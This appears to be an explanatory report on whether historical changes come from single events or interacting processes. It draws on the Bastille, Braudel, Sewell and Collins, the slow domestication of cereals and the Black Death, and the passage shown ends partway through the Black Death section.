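# Single events or interacting processes: how historical transformations happen, and how to recognise a turning point in AI

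## What counts as an event, a process and a turning point

Historians, sociologists and economists disagree about how large changes in human societies come about. Many accounts tie such a change to a single dated event, such as a battle, an invention, a death or the arrival of a plague. Other accounts treat the date as little more than a marker and attribute the change to developments in technology, belief, trade, government and climate that had influenced one another for decades or centuries. The disagreement has recently become practical, because some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cross a threshold on an identifiable date, such as the day a machine first becomes as capable as a person, while others expect no such day.

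In this report, an *event* is a change within a short time and a definite place, so one can date it. A *process* is a change made of many small steps over a long time, none of them decisive alone. A *stream* is one line of development (technological, cultural, economic, political or natural) that can act on others. A *trigger* is an event that sets off a change for which other conditions were already in place. A *turning point* is a period after which a trend or a social order follows a lasting new course. That period may last a week or a century, and the definition does not specify a cause.

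The fall of the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison in Paris, is the standard example. A crowd took it on 14 July 1789, and in 1880, according to the online history magazine Origins (2014), France made the storming its national holiday. Much was already under way by July 1789. TheCollector's *How the Storming of the Bastille Sparked the French Revolution* lists state debt, Enlightenment ideas, poor harvests and bread shortages among the pressures on the monarchy. According to Felix (2023), in *14 July 1789 the storming of the Bastille*, the Estates General, the old assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, had been deadlocked for six weeks because the nobles refused to deliberate in the same room as the commoners. The commoners' deputies then proclaimed themselves a National Assembly, and on 20 June they swore not to separate until France had a constitution. On 11 July, three days before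 the Bastille fell, the king dismissed Jacques Necker, a finance minister sympathetic to them, according to HeinOnline, a legal and historical database.

### Why at all, why then, why in that form

Asking whether the storming "caused" the French Revolution combines three questions. The first is why the monarchy broke down at all. Debt, hunger and the deadlock at Versailles help explain that, and all of them existed before the crowd marched. The second is why it broke down in July 1789 rather than a year or ten years later, and here Necker's dismissal matters a great deal. The third is why the breakdown took the form it did, with the violence of a crowd counting as an act of the nation. That depends on what happened at the fortress and how the deputies interpreted it over the following days.

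An event can explain when a change happened without explaining why it happened at all. A historian who shows that July 1789 would have passed quietly if Necker had kept his post is making a *counterfactual* claim, a claim about what would have happened if a given event or condition had been absent. The date then depended on a small thing, but the monarchy might still have fallen in 1790. *Contingency*, the degree to which an outcome would have differed if some small thing had gone differently, can therefore be high for the date of a change and low for the change itself. The reverse mistake, which is just as common, is to think that proving the old order was bankrupt also proves that a republic, a Terror and an emperor had to follow.

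### How much an event can do

Fernand Braudel (1902–1985), the French historian of the Mediterranean, gave events about as little importance as anyone has, calling them "crests of foam" on the tides of history. The lecture *Fernand Braudel and Global History* describes how he divided historical time into three layers. *Structure*, or the *longue durée*, covers geography, long-term climate and culture over thousands of years. *Conjoncture* covers economic and social movements over decades or centuries, such as the industrial revolution. The *événement*, or event, covers politics and diplomacy over days, weeks or a year, and includes the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571.

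His reasons were partly about method. In *Histoire et sciences sociales* (1958), Braudel called the event explosive and wrote that its smoke fills the minds of contemporaries, but that it hardly lasts. He granted that an event can seem to contain a long stretch of history, but argued that this happens only when the historian adds to it what it did not contain at first sight. Stanley (2017), in *The Temporal Order, Events and Social Change*, takes this to be a point about hindsight, since the link from an event to its distant effects becomes visible only later. Braudel also cited the economic historian Ernest Labrousse, who had identified the depression of 1774 to 1791, which began fifteen years before the fall of the Bastille, as one of the launching ramps of the French Revolution.

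Critics have long complained that Braudel fails to connect his layers. The historian Felix Gilbert, quoted in *Fernand Braudel and Global History*, thought the emphasis on the longue durée had made the gap between structure and event "almost unbridgeable". Weiner, a historian at Carleton College, suspected that the framework partly validated itself, because Braudel's book on the Mediterranean in the age of Philip II ends roughly where its plan began, with the king defeated and the sea victorious. The lecture adds the simpler objection that subject matter does not determine duration: monarchy is political and lasts for centuries, while a hurricane belongs to the climate and is over in days. Braudel conceded in 1958 that every part of life has its own short time span, and that political history need not be a history of events. The length of a change should therefore be treated separately from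 its subject matter, and much of the low opinion of politics that readers take from Braudel depends on confusing the two.

The American historian and sociologist William Sewell redefined events by their effects. *Sewell on history* (2009) quotes his definition of events as "that relatively rare subclass of happenings that significantly transforms structures". Happenings with no lasting effect don't qualify, so it is true by definition that events change structures. The substance of Sewell's position is in his cases, above all his study of the Bastille, *Historical events as transformations of structures* (1996), which he later included in his book *Logics of History*.

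*Storming the Bastille, and what makes an event revolutionary* (2015) reprints the main passages of the argument. The National Assembly had declared the people's will sovereign, but it was still struggling with the king, so nobody had a secure claim to speak for that will. This meant a violent crowd could pass for the nation. The king then yielded effective power to the Assembly. Once the deputies realised that the Parisians had won their battle for them, they began to describe the attack on the Bastille as a legitimate act of the sovereign people. This created a new political category, revolution in the modern sense, meaning an uprising that expresses the will of the people and puts a new regime in place. According to Origins, the storming was not intended as a revolutionary act.

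In Sewell's account, an event can have great power, but only under the right conditions. If the same crowd had taken the Bastille under a secure king, he would expect only a riot. His claim is also much more about the form the change took than about its cause, since it doesn't depend on the monarchy surviving if there had been no uprising that July.

An earlier paper, *Three Temporalities* (Sewell 1990), gives the general theory behind this. What happens early in a sequence limits what can happen later, which social scientists call path dependence. Events can also change the rules by which causes work. French nobles lost land, offices and tax privileges in the Revolution, which weakened them in the ordinary way. But by the time of the Terror, noble rank itself had turned from an asset into a danger, which no measurement of the nobles' resources in 1788 would have shown.

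Braudel and Sewell both face the difficulty of deciding where an event begins and ends. *Are there historical structures?* (2007) points out that historians treat "the French Revolution" as one thing, though it is a huge constellation of events and actions. Sewell admitted that the analyst draws the boundary arbitrarily, and Karla (2021), in *Controversial Chronologies*, takes up Sewell's study of the Bastille to look for firmer criteria. Anyone who asks whether a change was an event or a process has to name the time scale first. The Revolution is an event on the scale of a millennium, but the taking of the Bastille is a process on the scale of a week, with rumours, marches, negotiations and speeches.

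### The case against turning-point stories

In *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, the sociologist Randall Collins (2004) attacks the whole genre of counterfactual history. He reports a count by Brian Lowe of 500 books that imagine history taking another path. Of these, 32 percent centre on a war or battle, 25 percent on an election or political decision, 15 percent on the life or death of a leader, 11 percent on a religious figure and 7 percent on technology. Hardly anyone writes a book in which the modern economy fails to appear because one industrialist was never born. Collins thinks this is because people know too much about economic history, with its rival firms and multiple inventors, to believe such a story. If he is right, counterfactual stories are most convincing when readers know little about the causes of events.

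Collins mainly objects that these stories change one moment and ignore what would have happened next. If the Romans had won at the Teutoburg Forest in 9 CE, where German tribes destroyed a Roman army, they would still have lost somewhere else sooner or later, because an empire needs more resources for each mile it advances from its base. Collins compares such causes to wind in autumn. If one storm does not bring down the leaves, several will, and the amount of stormy weather matters more than any single gust. He applies the same reasoning to individuals. Weimar Germany had many right-wing paramilitary movements that were merging, and without Hitler another leader could have ended up at their head.

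Collins estimated from a survey of changes in political boundaries that shifts in the power of states take 30 to 50 years to work through. Events within that period are indeterminate in his theory and can speed up or slow down the pattern, but over longer periods history returns to its earlier course. He calls such an event a pseudo-turning point because it changes names, dates and places but not the structure. He allows for two kinds of real turning point. The first is a bottleneck, where several rare conditions must come together before a transformation can happen. His leading candidate is Jack Goldstone's theory of the Industrial Revolution, though he has doubts about it. The second is a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

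The window is open to some doubt because it is one scholar's estimate from one kind of data, and a forecast that allows decades of leeway is hard to prove wrong. Collins predicted in 1980 that the Soviet empire would collapse within 30 to 50 years. It was gone by the end of 1991, and he describes the prediction as correct but imprecise about timing. "Pseudo" is also an odd word for what it covers. He estimates that a German victory over Britain in 1940 would have shaped history until about 1980, which was the rest of their lives for most people alive in 1940. He also limits his verdict to war and state power, and writes that theory is not yet good enough to judge the economy or culture.

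Much of the disagreement between Sewell and Collins comes from their addressing different questions. Collins argues about why a change happens at all, Sewell mostly about the form it takes, and neither denies that events affect its timing. They still disagree about whether the effects of events last. Sewell thinks some events put the world on a new path for good, while Collins thinks the effects of nearly all events wear off.

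Comparing real cases gives better evidence on this than imagining unreal ones. Sewell draws on Howard Kimeldorf's study of American dockworkers, who did similar work on both coasts but formed opposite unions: durably socialist on the West Coast, conservative and full of racketeering in New York. Part of the difference predated the 1930s. Many western dockers came from lumbering and seafaring, trades with a habit of militancy, while New York hired from Irish and Italian immigrant communities with conservative institutions. The Depression and the labour unrest of the 1930s hit both coasts, so they help explain why unions formed then but not why the two differed. Local choices also contributed. Communists in San Francisco joined the existing moderate union and were in a position to lead the violent strike of 1934, while those in New York kept to separate unions and had no such chance. The men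 who had struck in 1934 then kept the western union on the left through the 1950s. The effect was lasting, but 25 years or so at most still fits inside Collins's window. The case shows that a strategy and a strike could set the form of a union, but it does not settle the disagreement between Sewell and Collins.

The historian David Motadel published "Are we at a Turning Point in World History?" in the Guardian on 28 January 2025. According to a critic on the New Zealand news site Scoop, Motadel sides with Braudel in arguing that major transformations are always processes that evolve over decades and then become visible through certain events, that sudden breaks are almost impossible, and that talk of inflection points is nothing new. The critic objects that the present collapse of an old order is the first to be global, and that historians are using past exaggerations as a reason not to look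 at it. The critic also points out that Motadel counts the natural environment among the things that barely change, even though it is now changing fast.

That last objection is the best one, because Braudel's slowest layer has begun to move within a human lifetime, so nobody can infer a change's speed from its layer. The rest of the reply is assertion, including the claim that only a revolution of the human heart will do. Still, Motadel's "always" is stronger than anything Collins was willing to defend. A long record of false alarms is a reason to start out sceptical about the next one, but it doesn't prove that the next one is false.

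### Why multiplied causes have no shares

People want to know how much each of several processes contributed to a change. Whether that question has an answer depends on how the processes combine.

Suppose first that the effects of three improvements add. Output starts at 1, each improvement adds 2, and output ends at 7. Removing any one improvement lowers output by 2. The three losses sum to 6, which is the whole gain, so each improvement gets a third of the credit.

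Now suppose that they multiply. Output starts at 1 and each of three factors doubles it, so it goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, a gain of 7. Undo any one doubling and output is 4, a loss of 4. The three losses sum to 12, more than the whole gain. Writing each doubling as (1 + 1) shows where the excess comes from:

(1 + 1)(1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 1 + 3 + 3 + 1

The leading 1 is the starting output. The first 3 is what the factors would add if each worked alone, the second 3 is what the three pairs add by working together, and the final 1 requires all three factors at once. Removing one factor eliminates its own contribution, those of two pairs, and the three-way contribution, for a total loss of 4. Adding the losses from removing each factor in turn therefore counts every pair's contribution twice and the three-way contribution three times. Most of the gain comes from combinations, so it can't be divided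 into separate shares for each cause. Crediting each factor with one of the three doublings is accurate and treats them equally, but it divides up the doublings rather than the output.

Causes that work this way are *complements*, meaning that each has more effect when there is more of the others. If the causes of 1789 were complements, it is meaningless to say that bread prices account for 40 percent of the Revolution, even with perfect data. The order in which causes arrive also affects how large each one looks. In the example, the first doubling adds 1 and the last adds 4, although the two are identical. A trigger comes last by definition, so it will tend to look larger than it was.

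Collins's bottleneck is the extreme case, in which one missing condition reduces the effect of all the others to zero. Suppose a transformation has three necessary conditions, each independently present in one region out of ten in any generation. All three would coincide in a given region once in a thousand generations on average. Fifty regions over twenty generations also provide a thousand chances, and the probability that the conditions coincide at least once is about 63 percent. A transformation can therefore be very unlikely in any given place but fairly likely somewhere, which is roughly Collins's argument against Goldstone. These numbers are invented, and Collins and Goldstone disagree about what the real ones were.

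### Thresholds and breaks in a trend

A slow change can have a sudden effect if nothing visible happens until it reaches some limit. Suppose a state has a steady revenue of 100 and an interest bill of 60 that grows by 1 a year. The state pays without visible trouble until just after year 40, when the bill exceeds its revenue and it defaults. A bad harvest that cut revenue to 95 for one year would do no lasting harm in year 10, when the bill is 70, but would cause a default in year 36, when the bill is 96. Even then, it would bring the default forward by only about five years. A historian could correctly describe this history as an event, by looking at the default alone, or as a process, by looking at the interest bill.

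To say that something changed course, one also needs a description of the course. A simple one for a measured quantity y at time t, with a possible break at date s, is

y(t) = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − s)·D

where D is 0 before s and 1 from then on. Before the break, y starts at a and rises by b a year. At the break it leaps by c, the *level jump*, a sudden rise above the earlier trend. Afterwards it rises by b + d a year, and d is the *slope change*, a lasting change in the rate of growth. A gift of land to a farmer is a level jump; a better way of breeding seed, improved every season, is a slope change. In the long run even a small d outweighs a large c, because its effect keeps accumulating.

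In the first years, though, a slope change is nearly invisible. If a quantity rises by 2 a year before the break and by 3 a year after it, d is 1, and a year after the break the quantity is 1 above its old path. That is well within the noise if single readings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3. Even an observer who knew the exact old slope and the date of the break would need about eight yearly readings, or thirteen with twice the scatter, before the new slope was two standard errors above the old one. A real observer knows neither, and anyone who tries every possible date and keeps the most striking will find breaks in pure noise, so they need stronger evidence. A large level jump is visible at once, but later readings are needed to distinguish a lasting change from a spike.

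Whether a graph appears to show a turning point also depends on its scale. Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year seems to take off in the recent past when plotted in ordinary units, whichever year the plot ends. On a logarithmic scale, the same series is a straight line. Self-reinforcing growth, where the percentage itself keeps rising, curves upward even on a logarithmic scale, but there may still be no particular date at which anything happened.

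### Four questions for every case

*Was there a datable event?* The adoption of farming has no exact date, unlike the assassination at Sarajevo in June 1914. Where a date exists, it matters whether people at the time used it or later writers chose it.

Asking what was already in place distinguishes a trigger from a cause that would have had the same effect anywhere. In France in 1789, the existing conditions included fifteen years of economic depression, a state in debt and an assembly that had already claimed sovereignty.

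*What happened where the event, or one of the conditions, was missing?* This question tests a causal claim better than the other three. Answering it requires comparing real cases, such as two coasts that went through the same Depression or two countries that had the same plague. If the change also happened in places the event never reached, the event determined at most the change's timing or form.

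People at the time could tell within days that the fall of the Bastille was a break with the past, but nobody in Paris could have known that summer whether the new order would last. In *Un depot précieux*, Adams finds from objects, texts and images of the first weeks that people saw the siege as a defining break. By 20 July the deputy Buzot was telling the Assembly that another revolution might be needed if despotism returned. Origins repeats the story that Louis XVI, on hearing of the Bastille, asked whether there was a rebellion, and that the duke de La Rochefoucauld answered, "No, Sire, a revolution!" That story is poor evidence, because remarks of this kind survive when they turn out to be right.

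## The adoption of farming

In 1936 the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe gave the name "Neolithic Revolution" to the change from hunting and gathering to growing crops and herding animals. The change was not a single event that someone could have announced as it happened. Childe borrowed the word "revolution" from the Industrial Revolution to convey the scale of the consequences, above all the growth in population, and did not claim that the change was quick. Economists still count farming among the main steps in long-run growth, and some writers on AI use it as a benchmark for how large a transformation can be.

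Later researchers did compress the change into something close to an event. Arranz-Otaegui and Roe (2023) quote the botanist Daniel Zohary, who held in 1989 that people in southwest Asia domesticated wheat, barley, pea, lentil, chickpea, bitter vetch and flax at the same time, or nearly so. This package then spread to Europe, Central Asia and the Nile Valley. Excavations have since shown that the process took millennia, but in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, the economists Bowles and Choi (2013) still call the advent of farming a cultural as well as a technological revolution.

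### From wild barley to a crop

Domestication is the process by which a plant or animal evolves to fit life under human management. Barley's domestication is the best documented among the cereals of southwest Asia.

People gathered wild barley long before anyone farmed. *When half is more than the whole*, a reconsideration of wheat domestication, cites 50,000- to 60,000-year-old barley seeds from Kebara cave and large numbers of wheat, barley and oat remains from Ohalo II, a 23,000-year-old camp. Gathering on this scale changed the plants little. A ripe wild ear shatters, falling apart and scattering its grain, so the plant sows itself.

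Next, people began to look after the plants while they were still wild, mostly in ways unlike later farming. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) studied two early villages in southern Jordan, Sharara and el-Hemmeh, in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*. The weed seeds found with the cereals there come from plants that grow in undisturbed ground, so nobody was tilling the soil every year. The villagers may instead have kept grazing animals off the cereal stands and occasionally resown them.

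Selection then began without anyone intending it. A mutation in either of two genes, BTR1 and BTR2, stops the ear from shattering. This is a handicap in the wild, because the seed stays on the stalk. But when people harvest a ripe field, they collect all of the mutant's grain and only some of the grain from normal ears, which have already dropped the rest. If the family sows next year's field from its store, mutants make up a slightly larger share of the new crop.

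The advantage of non-shattering plants depends on how people harvest and store seed. If people cut the ears green, before any have shattered, they gather both kinds equally and selection stops. Archaeologists think the villagers at el-Hemmeh harvested green, because some of the early barley there has torn scars. Adding seed from wild stands to the store also undoes part of each year's selection.

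In the last step, people and their crops come to depend fully on each other. Barley that no longer sheds its seed needs people to thresh and sow it, and people who live on barley need the harvest. These two dependences can develop at very different times. *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago, but came to rely on them more than on wild nuts only within the last 2,000 years.

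### How long it took

Researchers once expected the third step to be fast. In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies published the results of growing and harvesting wild wheat by primitive methods. From work of this kind, specialists inferred that sickle harvesting would domesticate a cereal in 20 to 200 years (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017, *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*).

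Charred remains can show how quickly wheat was domesticated, because a wild ear shatters and leaves a smooth scar, while a domestic ear has to be threshed, which leaves a rough one. *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006), by Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox, gave early evidence against the view that domestication was fast. According to Science News' *Early farmers took time to tame wheat* (2006), they examined 804 pieces of wheat ear from four villages in Turkey and Syria. The oldest village, first inhabited about 10,200 years ago, had no domestic wheat, and one about 9,250 years old had a little. Shattering wheat was still common in fields some 7,500 years ago.

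For barley, Allaby and colleagues find almost only shattering ears before 9500 BC. Non-shattering ears make up as much as 30 percent at a few sites between 9000 and 8500 BC, and apparently 100 percent at some sites after 7400 BC. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the whole change took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years in the Old World cereals they studied.

A little algebra shows how weak the selection must have been. Let p be the share of non-shattering plants and s their advantage, so that each leaves 1 + s descendants in the next crop for every one that a shattering plant leaves. Each harvest multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 1 + s. To go from 1 percent to 99 percent, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, and with one crop a year the time in years is

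t = 2 ln 99 / ln(1 + s) ≈ 9.2 / ln(1 + s)

The formula treats plants as breeding true, which is nearly right, since Allaby and colleagues assume that these cereals fertilise themselves 98 percent of the time. Domestication in 20 years requires an advantage of 58 percent, and domestication in 200 years requires 5 percent. An advantage of 0.3 percent, typical of the values that Allaby and colleagues calculate for the middle of the process, takes about 3,000 years. At the halfway point, it raises the share of non-shattering plants by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, or 3 points over forty years of farming, which is too slow for any farmer to have seen.

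The pace also varied. In barley, the advantage rose from under 0.2 percent to over 0.3 percent during the ninth millennium BC, and to over 0.5 percent in the northern Levant (roughly Syria and its surroundings), where the rise coincides with new kinds of sickle. The southern Levant shows no such rise. This is a slope change, in the previous section's terms, and it came from a change in harvesting habits well after cultivation had begun.

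These coefficients are less certain than the percentages they are based on. No excavated site spans the whole process, so Allaby and colleagues link sites into chains. Where several links are possible, they favour those that require weaker selection, which biases the result towards slow change. Fuller and colleagues had earlier estimated an advantage of about 10 percent for barley and einkorn wheat. By the formula above, that would complete the change in a century, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 2,000 years. Allaby and colleagues also project the start of selection on southern Levantine barley back to about 20,000 BC. That projection deserves little weight, because it starts from low counts of rough scars, and about 10 percent of scars are rough even in modern wild barley.

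*When half is more than the whole* warns that the changing proportions of wild and domestic ears may not show that domestication was slow. A village that already grew domestic wheat might have kept gathering wild wheat in the hills, and the mixture in its rubbish would then look like a half-domesticated crop. A rising share of domestic ears across a region could likewise reflect the spread of a crop that had evolved quickly in one place. Genetic evidence allows for such a spread, since *Episodes of gene flow and selection* concludes that a single founding population in the western Fertile Crescent can account for patterns in barley that others had interpreted as several domestications.

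A crop with a single origin could still have been domesticated slowly, and the best evidence for slow domestication comes from places where the crop changed within a single settlement. At Tianluoshan, a rice-growing settlement in China's Lower Yangtze valley, the share of non-shattering rice rose gradually over 300 to 400 years of occupation. Across the valley, it rose from under 15 percent around 5700 BC to about 47 percent a millennium later. *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* describes a general shift among specialists from seeing domestication as rapid to seeing it as protracted.

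The 2026 work in Jordan makes the beginning even harder to date. Archaeologists had taken large grains as a sign of cultivation, reasoning that tillage buries seed deeper and so favours bigger seeds. At el-Hemmeh, the ears changed from wild to domestic between the early settlement (about 9400 to 8700 BC) and the later one (7500 to 7000 BC), but the average barley grain hardly grew, from 2.40 by 1.64 millimetres to 2.47 by 1.77. Carbon isotopes, which reflect how much water a plant had, show that bigger grains tended to come from wetter ground, though water accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Whitlam and colleagues suggest that well-watered plants first produced larger grains without any genetic change, and that people then tended those stands more carefully, which was followed by non-shattering ears and finally by genes for larger grain. This sequence is still a hypothesis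 based on two sites. El-Hemmeh also cannot show how fast the change happened, because its two settlements are 1,200 years apart.

### Climate, villages, population and property

Slow evolution in the plant does not explain why people began to cultivate it. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) proposed a climatic explanation in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* The Pleistocene is the epoch of the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warmer and steadier period that followed, from about 11,700 years ago. Ice and ocean cores show that the last glacial climate was dry, low in the carbon dioxide that plants need, and extremely variable over short periods. UC Davis' *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing* describes temperatures that sometimes swung from warm to glacial. People who depended on one crop would soon have lost it. The climate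 explains well why people did not farm before the Holocene, even though they were already as capable as their descendants. The claim that farming was mandatory during the Holocene is harder to defend, because parts of California and Australia suited crops, yet the people there did not take up farming until Europeans arrived.

People in the Levant lived in villages before they grew crops. The Natufians, who lived there by 13,500 years ago, stayed in one place for most or all of the year while living on wild food. A settled household can store grain and sow some of it later, which is difficult for mobile bands. But in Mexico, people grew maize for about 5,000 years before they lived in settled villages, so settlement can help cultivation but isn't necessary for it.

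Population growth is the oldest of these explanations and, on present evidence, the weakest. In this account, growing groups ran short of wild food and turned to crops, which feed more people per acre. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) finds little recent support for it. *New Discovery of Wild Cereal Foraging*, from the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, adds that people in southern Uzbekistan were cutting wild barley with sickle blades at least 9,200 years ago, far from the crowded sites of the Fertile Crescent. Population matters more after the adoption of farming, because farming supported denser populations, which cannot easily go back to foraging.

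Bowles and Choi begin by asking what incentive foragers had to farm. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, the first farmers almost certainly produced no more calories per hour of labour than the foragers they eventually replaced. Mobile foragers also shared food widely. If five families shared everything equally, a family that cleared, sowed and guarded a field would do all the work and keep a fifth of the harvest. Farming therefore needed private property, but wild plants and game are hard to own because they are scattered over a wide territory. A field, a store or a herd is easier to own because someone can mark and defend it. In Bowles and Choi's model, farming and private property each made the other workable, and the first farmers were rare groups of settled foragers who already had some property.

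The argument explains why people who understood plants well did not sow them, and it is the only one of the four that deals with what a single household stood to gain. The evidence for it is indirect, because property rights leave few archaeological traces. It also fits the Levant better than Mexico or New Guinea, where cultivators remained mobile for thousands of years.

In the Levant, these processes seem to have complemented one another, so the result can't be divided into separate shares for each. Steadier weather made a field worth owning, a permanent house gave the owner somewhere to store seed, and sowing that seed slowly produced a plant that yielded enough to justify the work.

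### Independent origins as a test

Farming began separately in perhaps more than 20 places, according to Fuller and colleagues, which makes it the closest thing in prehistory to a repeated experiment. The dates below, all from their review, mark the earliest clear evidence of cultivation or of a domestic plant. Farming may have begun earlier, especially with roots and tubers, which preserve badly.

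| Region | Crops | Evidence (years ago) | Settled villages first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | barley, wheat | from about 11,500 | largely |
| Mexico | maize | by 8,700 | no |
| Northern China | millets | by 8,000 | no |
| Yangtze valley | rice | about 8,000 | yes |
| New Guinea | banana, taro, yams | 7,000 to 6,400 | no |
| Eastern North America | several seed crops | about 5,000 | no |
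| West Africa | pearl millet | by 4,000 | no |

Farming began more than once, so it cannot have depended on one inventor, one village or one local disaster. No event on the Euphrates led anyone in Mexico to plant maize. *Transition From Wild to Domesticated Pearl Millet* reports that grains from Mali increased in size by about 0.01 percent a year from 4500 to 2200 BC, and then by about 0.04 percent a year. Barley also changed slowly for a long time before the pace picked up.

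All seven of these origins fall within the last 12,000 years. If each had been equally likely to fall at any time in the past 50,000 years, the chance of this would be (12/50)⁷, or about 1 in 22,000. Something that all the regions had in common must have changed. Climate is the obvious candidate, though people everywhere had also been accumulating knowledge of plants.

The seven cases were independent of one another, but all occurred in the Holocene climate, which weakens the test in one respect. They show that farming was likely to arise somewhere once the climate had settled, but not that it would have arisen if the ice age had continued. They also do not show that it was bound to arise in any particular place. When farmers expanded into neighbouring areas, they made it impossible to know whether the people there would have started farming on their own.

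The range of starting dates also shows that steadier weather was not enough to bring about farming, since West Africa and eastern North America lagged the Levant by six or seven thousand years. People began cultivating maize and Chinese millet as local conditions improved, whereas cultivation in West Africa and southern India began after the land became drier. The Holocene made farming possible, but when it began in each region depended on local conditions.

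### The Younger Dryas as a trigger

The strongest candidate for a datable cause is the Younger Dryas, a return to near-glacial cold between about 12,900 and 11,700 years ago. In *New evidence of Lateglacial cereal cultivation at Abu Hureyra on the Euphrates* (2001), Hillman, Hedges and colleagues call it the "primary trigger" for cultivation at Abu Hureyra, a village in Syria. The wild plants that had fed the villagers for at least four centuries declined steeply when the climate turned cold and dry. On this account, the villagers responded by sowing cereals, rye among the first, by at least 13,000 years ago. The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis proposes an even sharper event, in which comet fragments set off the cold and destroyed the village, but it remains heavily disputed.

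The proposal is coherent as an account of a trigger in the strict sense, since a population already settled and dependent on wild cereals would have been hurt more by their loss than a mobile one. But the botanical evidence is thin. It relies heavily on one site and a few plump rye grains, and charred wild rye is hard to tell from wild einkorn. Specialists have since re-examined the finds, for example in *Reassessing the evidence for the cultivation of wild crops* (2010), and Bowles and Choi list adverse climate among the explanations that recent evidence does little to support.

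Even with better rye grains, it would be hard to explain farming by the Younger Dryas alone, because the last ice age had many abrupt cold swings and none of the earlier ones is known to have produced farming. If this one did, the difference lay in how people in the Levant had changed by then. The other regions in the table started after the cold had ended, most of them thousands of years after. If Hillman and colleagues are right about the rye, the first sowing on one stretch of the Euphrates took place during the Younger Dryas, some 3,500 years before the domestic barley and emmer of el-Hemmeh.

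## The Black Death and its different consequences across Europe

Chroniclers could date the arrival of the Black Death to the month, a precision that is impossible for the start of farming. Ships brought plague, a disease caused by the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, to the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed 30 to 50 percent of the people of Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. Because the disease left fields, tools and buildings intact and reached societies with different laws, crops and landlords, its effects are easier to separate from those of existing conditions than in most cases.

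### How plague reached Italy

Plague was killing people in Central Asia almost a decade before it entered the Mediterranean in 1347. *The source of the Black Death in fourteenth-century central Eurasia*, an ancient-DNA study, traces the pandemic's strains to an ancestor near Lake Issyk-Kul in Kyrgyzstan, where tombstones from 1338 and 1339 give "pestilence" as the cause of death. In December 2025 the historian Martin Bauch and the geographer Ulf Büntgen proposed an explanation for why it reached the Mediterranean when it did.

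University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events* argues that the plague's spread to Europe began with one or more eruptions around 1345, which filled the upper air with a haze that dimmed the sun. Cold, wet summers followed in southern Europe from 1345 to 1347, and harvests failed. Venice and Genoa, which had built up distant sources of grain after earlier famines, turned to the Black Sea. A trade war with the Golden Horde, the Mongol state on its northern shore, had closed that source, but The Debrief reports that Venice lifted its embargo in April 1347. Ships returned with grain later that year and probably also carried infected fleas, which can live on grain dust. According to Live Science's *Volcanic eruption triggered 'butterfly effect' that led to the Black Death*, the first human cases in Venice appeared a few weeks after the last grain ships arrived.

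The evidence comes from several independent sources. Ice at both poles contains similar amounts of sulphate from about 1345, which points to an eruption in the tropics. Trees in the Pyrenees formed "blue rings", a sign of cold summers, for three years in a row. City records document the high prices and the search for grain. Science News' *A volcanic eruption might have helped bring the Black Plague to Europe* adds that the grain ships' routes around Italy closely match the first outbreaks.

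The volcano is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody has identified it and Büntgen calls the cooling "nothing super striking" in *Volcanoes may have helped spread the Black Death* (Wilke, 2025). But the rest of the argument does not depend on the volcano, because written records document the crop failures directly. The historian Hannah Barker had already linked the spread of plague to the grain trade in 2021. In her account, plague crossed the Black Sea because the two sides made peace, whereas in an older account sailors carried it to Italy as they fled a battle.

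Bauch's best test compares cities. He says Milan and Rome most probably escaped the plague, apparently because they did not need imported grain after 1345. But Jedwab and colleagues find no correlation between a city's death rate and its size, density, transport links or access to trade. This fits poorly with the idea that the grain trade determined the course of the epidemic, although trade could have determined which ports had plague first without affecting how many people died.

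Barker told Wilke that the pandemic needed every one of these factors. Bauch and Büntgen take a more defensible position, allowing that ships might have brought plague sooner or later anyway. Jedwab and colleagues point out that plague was at Astrakhan on the Caspian Sea in 1345 and could have travelled by river to Moscow and Novgorod, or from the Crimea up the Danube to Vienna. Because there were so many possible routes, the failed harvests better explain the date and port of entry than why Europe had a plague at all. The historian Monica Green makes a similar distinction in Live Science. She thinks the eruption helps explain when the Black Death happened, but that it spread as it did because infected rodents had already established local reservoirs of the disease.

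Researchers still dispute how those reservoirs formed. The University of Exeter's *Myths about rapid spread of the Black Death* describes a study that rejects the idea that the bacterium travelled 3,000 miles overland in under a decade. In DW's *Medieval plague caused by volcano eruption, researchers say* (2025), Bauch says his account is only one of several potential explanations. If that account is right, the plague was an outside shock to an English village but not entirely to Venice, whose famine-prevention policy had helped to bring it in.

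### An uneven death toll

Jedwab and colleagues estimate that the Black Death killed about 50 percent of people in Italy and 55 percent in England, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. Losses also differed widely between neighbouring towns, with Trento losing about 80 percent of its people and Verona about 45 percent. Because so little about a town predicts its losses, economists can treat the differences as largely random and compare what happened afterwards.

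Most written evidence on mortality comes from a few well-documented areas, many of them urban, while at least three-quarters of the population of every region lived in the countryside. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, used pollen to fill this gap. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so losing half the population should have reduced the area under cereals and let scrub and then forest return. They collected 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands and grouped the sites into 21 regions. For each plant at each site, they subtracted the average for 1250 to 1450 and divided by the standard deviation to put the sites on a common scale. They then compared the centuries before and after the plague, and redrew the data at random 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

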